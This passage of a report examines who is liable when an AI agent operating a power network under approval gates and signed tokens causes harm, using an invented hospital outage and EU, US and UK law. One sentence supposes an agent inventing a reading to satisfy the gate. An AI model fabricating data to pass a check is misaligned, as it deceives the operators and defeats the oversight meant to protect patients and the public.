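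Each substation should keep its own copy of the log and forward it when a lost connection is restored, because the most important events may happen during the outage. The log also has to show whether each command was refused, sent but not confirmed, or confirmed.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Several decisions still rest on each operator's judgement:

- **Should cancelling a token always start the way back?** Starting it automatically avoids leaving a job half done, but it moves equipment at a moment when someone has just decided that something is wrong.
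- **How long should a command remain valid if the approval service is unreachable?** The trade-off is the same as for a gate that loses contact, and Santos-Grueiro did not test such outages.
- **Who may renew a token for an absent engineer?** A deputy may not know why she approved the work, and an organisation's signature may not identify anyone who does.
- **How quickly must a person be able to take over before the operator can count on it?** Driving studies give times in seconds, but a control room needs figures for each kind of fault.
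- **When should an agent regain its authority after a failure?** California asked Waymo to prove that its correction works and gave no timetable. For an agent on a power network, there is no accepted number of fault-free days or trials.

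## Who is liable when an authorised action causes harm

Good logs can show what happened in an accident, but who is liable is a question of law. A valid intent token does not settle it, because the people who were hurt never agreed to the token, and the person who signed it may not be the one whose mistake caused the harm.

### An invented accident

Suppose lines L7 and L8 on the invented network together supply the hospital with 9 MW. At 14:00 the shift engineer signs a token that lets the agent open L7 for an inspection, on condition that L8 can carry the load alone. The equipment register lists L8's rating as 12 MW, but the true rating is 8 MW because the contractor who surveyed the line missed a section of thinner cable.

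The agent proposes to open L7. The gate predicts a flow of 9 MW on L8, compares it with the 12 MW limit and releases the command. L8 overheats. Engineers had set its relay using the same register, so the relay does not disconnect the line in time, and the cable fails at 14:40. The hospital's standby generator starts late, and a patient on a ventilator suffers brain damage.

The agent stayed within its limits and the gate worked as designed. The patient could still have a claim against several parties.

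### Negligence, product liability and contract

To prove *negligence*, the patient would have to show that someone who owed them a duty of care was careless and that this carelessness caused their injury. Courts ask what a reasonable person or company would have done with the information available at the time, so a rating that turned out to be wrong does not by itself prove carelessness.

Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by its defective product even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. The patient would have to prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

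A *contract* lets companies agree in advance who bears which loss, but it normally binds only those who agreed to it. The patient has no contract with the gate's supplier or the surveyor, but the operator has one with each and may use those contracts to recover what it pays the patient.

| Party | Main argument against it | Main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | It relied on one unchecked rating for both the gate and the relay | It hired a competent surveyor and saw no sign of an error |
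| Shift engineer | She approved the opening of L7 | She had no reason to doubt the register |
| Gate's supplier | The gate exists to stop commands like this one | It applied the limits and data that the operator gave it |
| Model's developer | The agent proposed a harmful command | The command was what the engineer wanted, and any competent engineer with the same data might have given it |
| Surveyor | It supplied the wrong figure | The operator should have checked it |

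The operator and the surveyor are the most exposed to negligence claims. The operator chose to let one register entry defeat both the control and the protection, and the patient's lawyers could cite HSE's advice to keep the two independent as the standard it should have met. The surveyor's liability depends on whether it owed a duty of care to people it never dealt with, which varies between countries.

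The engineer is unlikely to be sued for damages. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work (*vicarious liability*), and the operator has more money than she does. She could still lose her job or face prosecution. In Britain, for example, section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employees to take reasonable care for the safety of others.

The hospital's own losses may be harder to recover than damages for the patient's injury. In the 1972 English case *Spartan Steel v Martin*, a contractor cut a cable and stopped a steelworks for over 14 hours. The steel company recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on further batches it could have made. On the same reasoning, the invented hospital could claim for ruined medicines but not for lost income from cancelled operations.

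### What the EU's revised directive covers

The largest change in European law is the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. An official correction changed the start from "after 9 December" to after 8 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), but some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, give the uncorrected date.

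Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. A gate that the operator installed in 2025 would therefore fall under the old rules, unless a later change, such as a software update, was substantial enough to make it a new product.

The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the operator's own machines or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. An operator that builds its own agent or gate could therefore be strictly liable for it, and also liable for negligence in using it.

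Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. A claim would cover the patient's injury and damage to private property, such as food that spoiled in a neighbour's freezer. It would not cover the hospital's medicines, because the hospital uses them only professionally, or lost income alone.

### Whether the gate was defective

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm (the recitals' example), a court must consider any failure to do so.

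The patient would argue that a gate is this kind of product, and that a reasonable gate would have compared L8's rating with the cable's temperature or history. The supplier would reply that it sold a program for enforcing limits, not for surveying cables, and could add that the existence of a better product does not by itself make its own defective. A line in the manual telling operators to check their ratings would help the supplier only a little, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

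The claim against the model's developer is weaker. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, but the engineer expected the agent to open L7. The claim would be stronger if the agent had invented a reading to satisfy the gate.

The rating itself raises a harder question, because information is not a product under the Directive. The answer may depend on how the figure reached the gate:

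- If the surveyor sent a report and a clerk typed 12 MW into the register, the figure is probably just information, and the patient would have to prove negligence.
- If the gate's supplier provided ratings through a continuous data service that the gate needed in order to work, the service could count as a component of the gate. The Directive gives live traffic data in a navigation system as an example of such a service.
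- If the cable's maker had printed the wrong rating on the cable, the labelling could make the cable itself defective.

An operator should therefore find out, before an accident, who supplies each safety-critical figure and on what legal terms.

### Evidence and presumptions

A patient cannot easily find out why a gate released a command. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the Directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in a form that is easy to understand. The court must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary. The defendant can also ask for evidence from her.

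A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The second condition covers a product that lacks logging equipment required by law. A high-risk agent without proper logs would therefore be hard to defend once the AI Act's logging duties apply.

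A further presumption covers technically complex cases. If proving the defect or its link to the damage would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Complete logs could help the gate's supplier by showing that the gate read 12 MW from the register, which explains the accident without any fault in the gate's code. They would hurt the operator if they also showed that staff had dismissed the gate's warning about an old, unverified rating. Similarly, the safety case is evidence of care if the operator followed it, but if it listed wrong ratings as a danger and nobody checked the ratings, it is evidence that the operator knew of the risk.

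Under the Directive, a claimant has three years to sue from the date she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which is far too short to cover these periods. The invented operator should therefore keep the records of any harmful event, and of the gate and register versions in use at the time, for at least ten years.

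### Sharing the cost

If two companies are liable under the Directive for the same damage, the claimant can collect the full amount from either. Suppose a court awards the patient €3 million and finds both the gate's supplier and the agent's developer liable. Even if the supplier is only one-third responsible, the patient can collect all €3 million from it. The supplier then has to recover €2 million from the developer, and loses that money if the developer is insolvent.

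A liable company owes the patient the same amount even if a third party contributed to the harm. This applies to the late standby generator, and it would apply to an attacker who exploited a weakness in the gate. Neither a contract nor a financial ceiling in national law can reduce the amount. Companies have more freedom to limit their liability in payments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by their AI agents, and notes that the Directive covers harm to people but not lost money.

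Contracts still determine who ultimately bears the cost. Reed Smith advise companies to settle who is responsible for safety-related updates and to secure access to the information they would need to defend a claim. For the invented network, the contracts should also specify who verifies ratings, how often, and who pays if a rating is wrong. As an exception that protects small software companies, a manufacturer that builds their software into its product may agree not to recover its losses from them.

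### National adoption and the missing AI directive

A directive generally takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three EU countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, while the rest of the UK keeps its own.

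In a country that misses the deadline, the patient would generally have to rely on existing national law when suing a private company. The patient might be able to enforce the directive directly against a state-controlled utility, because EU law sometimes allows this against public bodies.

The national laws will also differ in places. Finland does not let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, which could matter for a new kind of failure in an AI agent. Reed Smith add that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for the presumption in complex cases, and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

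None of this helps the patient much if the operator was careless but is not a manufacturer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The patient's negligence claim against the operator therefore depends on national rules of proof, even though the operator may hold most of the evidence.

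Some politicians want to revive the idea. Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties remain divided.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most claims depend on state law. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The AI LEAD Act,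 a bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under this law, the invented operator could still argue that the surveyor was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the accident.

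A jury may divide responsibility between a company and the person supervising its automation, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot hit a parked car while looking for his dropped phone, killing a young woman and injuring her companion. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla contested the verdict. Unlike a manufacturer under the EU Directive, Tesla did not have to pay the driver's share of the compensation.

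On negligence, some US judges use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is one that a reasonable party would take if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it and *L* the loss. Suppose it costs $4,000 to check L8's rating, and leaving it unchecked carries a one in 1,000 chance of an accident costing $10 million. The expected loss is $10,000, so the operator should have checked. At one chance in 10,000, the expected loss is $1,000 and the formula would excuse it. The result depends on a probability that, for new technology, nobody knows well.

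### A law that names the responsible company in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids much of the argument over who is responsible. Before ministers can authorise a self-driving vehicle, a company must accept the role of *authorised self-driving entity* and answer to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A person who is in charge generally commits no offence because of how the vehicle drives itself, but must take over when properly prompted. A company can commit a crime by giving the regulator false safety information or withholding safety information.

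An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for victims. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian does not have to prove whether the software, a sensor or a wrong map caused the accident.

In the invented accident, a similar law would require the operator's insurer to pay the patient and then claim the money back from the surveyor. It would also protect the engineer from prosecution for a command she had no reason to question. This would be better for the patient than any of the routes above. It would be harder to fund for a power network than for cars, because car insurance is already compulsory and a crash usually hurts only a few people, while one blackout can hurt thousands.

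### Does a signature clarify responsibility or shift the blame?

A signed token settles some disputes. The operator cannot later pretend that a supplier started the work, and the engineer can prove that she never approved an action outside the limits. In *Response to Consultation*, an individual submission to the Financial Stability Board, Erik P compares this with a cash machine, where several institutions check their own conditions before it pays out and "the record allocates liability afterward". He proposes that each AI action should likewise require proof of authority and of who is responsible, and leave a signed receipt. He has patent applications in this area.

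The comparison overstates what a record can do. When a cash machine pays the wrong person, laws and contracts between the banks determine who bears the loss, and the record provides only the facts. A receipt naming the shift engineer as the responsible party would not make her responsible for a cable survey.

The record may even make the engineer look guilty, since her name is on the token while the surveyor's mistake is one number among thousands. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking away from the road, so the case differs from the engineer's, but it shows how easily the last person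 in the chain can be blamed.

The token is unfair to the engineer if the operator treats her signature as approval of everything that follows, because she is then punished for facts she could not see. A better design would have each person sign for what they know. The engineer would approve opening L7 this afternoon, the engineers who wrote the template would approve its conditions, and whoever maintains the register would vouch for the ratings and give the date of the last check. The token would record the version each of them signed. After the accident, investigators would be able to trace the signatures to the survey instead of stopping at the engineer.

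The operator should give the person approving an action enough time and information to refuse it, and should record what her screen showed, because a signature obtained in five seconds during a storm is poor evidence of informed approval.

### Mandato's legal reading of a signed mandate

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, makes the most detailed attempt to connect signed permissions to European law. The name refers to a contract in Italian civil law under which one person acts for another. In Racioppi's design, a principal signs a *mandate* containing one or more grants, each of the form

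*g* = (*τ*, *Π*, *κ*, *q*).

Here *τ* is the tool the agent may use, *Π* the constraints on the values it may enter, *κ* the level of oversight ("auto", "confirm" or "forbid") and *q* any quota. Mandato's gate permits a call if a valid grant covers it and *κ* is "auto", refers it to a person if *κ* is "confirm", and refuses it in every other case.

Racioppi maps this mechanism to five parts of European law:

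| Law | What Mandato offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logging | A log of every decision that outsiders can verify | What happened to the equipment afterwards |
| AI Act, human oversight | The principal sets the oversight level for each grant | Whether the approver understands the command |
| GDPR, the data protection law | Signed mandates with a stated purpose, and less personal data in the log | Anything that does not involve personal data |
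| NIS 2, cybersecurity | Proof that management approved the agent's access | Whether the approved measures are adequate |
| eIDAS 2, electronic identity and signatures | Signatures and timestamps with recognised legal effect | Help from certified providers, which is still planned |

The mapping leaves out the Product Liability Directive, which matters more to the injured patient than anything it includes. Racioppi also acknowledges that treating a mandate as a legal act of delegation is "not settled doctrine". The analogy to an Italian mandate explains the principal's side better than the agent's, because an AI agent, unlike a human one, cannot owe duties of care or be sued for breaking them.

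Mandato also lets a principal approve an action afterwards by adding a signed record without changing the original. That may help settle whether an agent's purchase binds a company. It would not affect the patient's claim, and an operator should not press an engineer to sign such a record after an accident.

The log is the most useful part for a court. Hashes link its records, as in Williams's draft, and an outside service timestamps a summary of the log at intervals. Under the eIDAS rules, a court presumes that the date on a certified provider's timestamp is right and the data unchanged. This matters because the operator keeps the log and may also be the defendant. The operator could still drop records before the next timestamp, as Racioppi accepts. If timestamps were hourly and the next was due at 15:00, the invented operator would have 20 minutes to drop records after the cable failed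 at 14:40. More frequent timestamps, or a copy held by someone else, would narrow that gap.

Mandato is still being built and has not yet been evaluated. Racioppi plans to measure whether the gate adds less than 5% to a tool's typical running time in 95% of calls, whether the log stays complete when parts of the system fail, and how long people take to confirm an action. An operator can therefore use the legal analysis but should not cite Mandato as a proven control.

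### Limits on what utilities pay

Electricity companies often have protection that other defendants lack. In the United States, regulator-approved terms of service commonly exclude a utility's liability for supply interruptions caused by ordinary negligence. Courts may also limit who can sue. During the 1977 New York blackout, the tenant Julius Strauss fell on the dark stairs of his building. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected his claim against the utility, Con Edison, because his landlord was the customer for the stair lighting. A jury in another case had found Con Edison grossly negligent in the blackout, but the court feared unlimited liability to millions of people. The invented patient would face the same objection in New York, since the hospital is the utility's customer.

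German rules for low-voltage connections cap a grid operator's liability to each of its customers at €5,000 for property damage from an interruption, unless the operator acted intentionally or with gross negligence. They do not cap liability for personal injury.

The EU Directive forbids such limits, but only on claims under the Directive itself. It counts electricity as a product, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014, under the earlier law, that a grid operator was liable as a manufacturer when excessive voltage damaged a customer's appliances. It is much less clear that electricity can be defective when it fails to arrive. If it cannot, the patient's strict liability claim has to allege a defect in the gate, the agent or the cable. The Directive leaves nuclear accidents to international conventions, which make the plant's operator liable regardless of who caused the accident.

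These limits shift costs towards suppliers. If the operator's terms protect it from the patient's claim, she has more reason to sue the company that sold the gate, which has no such protection.

### Insurance

An operator's existing insurance policies may not cover an AI agent. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds one to a general liability policy could refuse to pay for harm caused by an agent built on a language model. Cyber policies often exclude bodily injury, so the operator could have no cover for the invented patient's claim under either policy.

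In Europe, Reed Smith advises companies to review their product, cyber and professional liability cover against the new directive. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release aimed at insurance brokers, warns that the German law may open gaps in business policies. The concern is reasonable because liability under the Directive is uncapped and could exceed a policy's maximum payout, although brokers do earn money from new policies.

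Signed tokens and complete logs could make an agent easier to insure, as Erik P argues, because an insurer can see what the agent was permitted to do and establish the cause of a loss. But they do not supply the loss history that insurers use to set prices. A policy might also apply only while the gate is in use. The hypothetical operator should check that it stays covered when the engineer bypasses the gate in an emergency override, and after the model is updated.

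### What courts have yet to decide

How the Directive treats gates and ratings will stay uncertain for years, because it covers only new products and cases take time to reach the higher courts. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) makes the same point about the new rules in general.

Courts also have to decide how much a signatory must check before signing. A judge could expect the engineer only to read the limits, or also to question a rating that nobody had verified for ten years. The decision will affect whether engineers are willing to sign.

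An operator that gives an agent control without a gate might also be negligent, even if few other operators use one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tugs at the time had none. The radios were cheap and known to work. There is much less evidence that gates for physical equipment work, so a court might not yet expect every careful operator to use them.

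Finally, a developer may change a model after the operator has tested it. If the new version proposes more hazardous commands and one gets through and causes harm, existing law allows a claim against the developer, who controlled the update; the operator, who chose to keep the agent running; and the supplier, whose gate missed the command. But it gives little guidance on how they should divide the cost.
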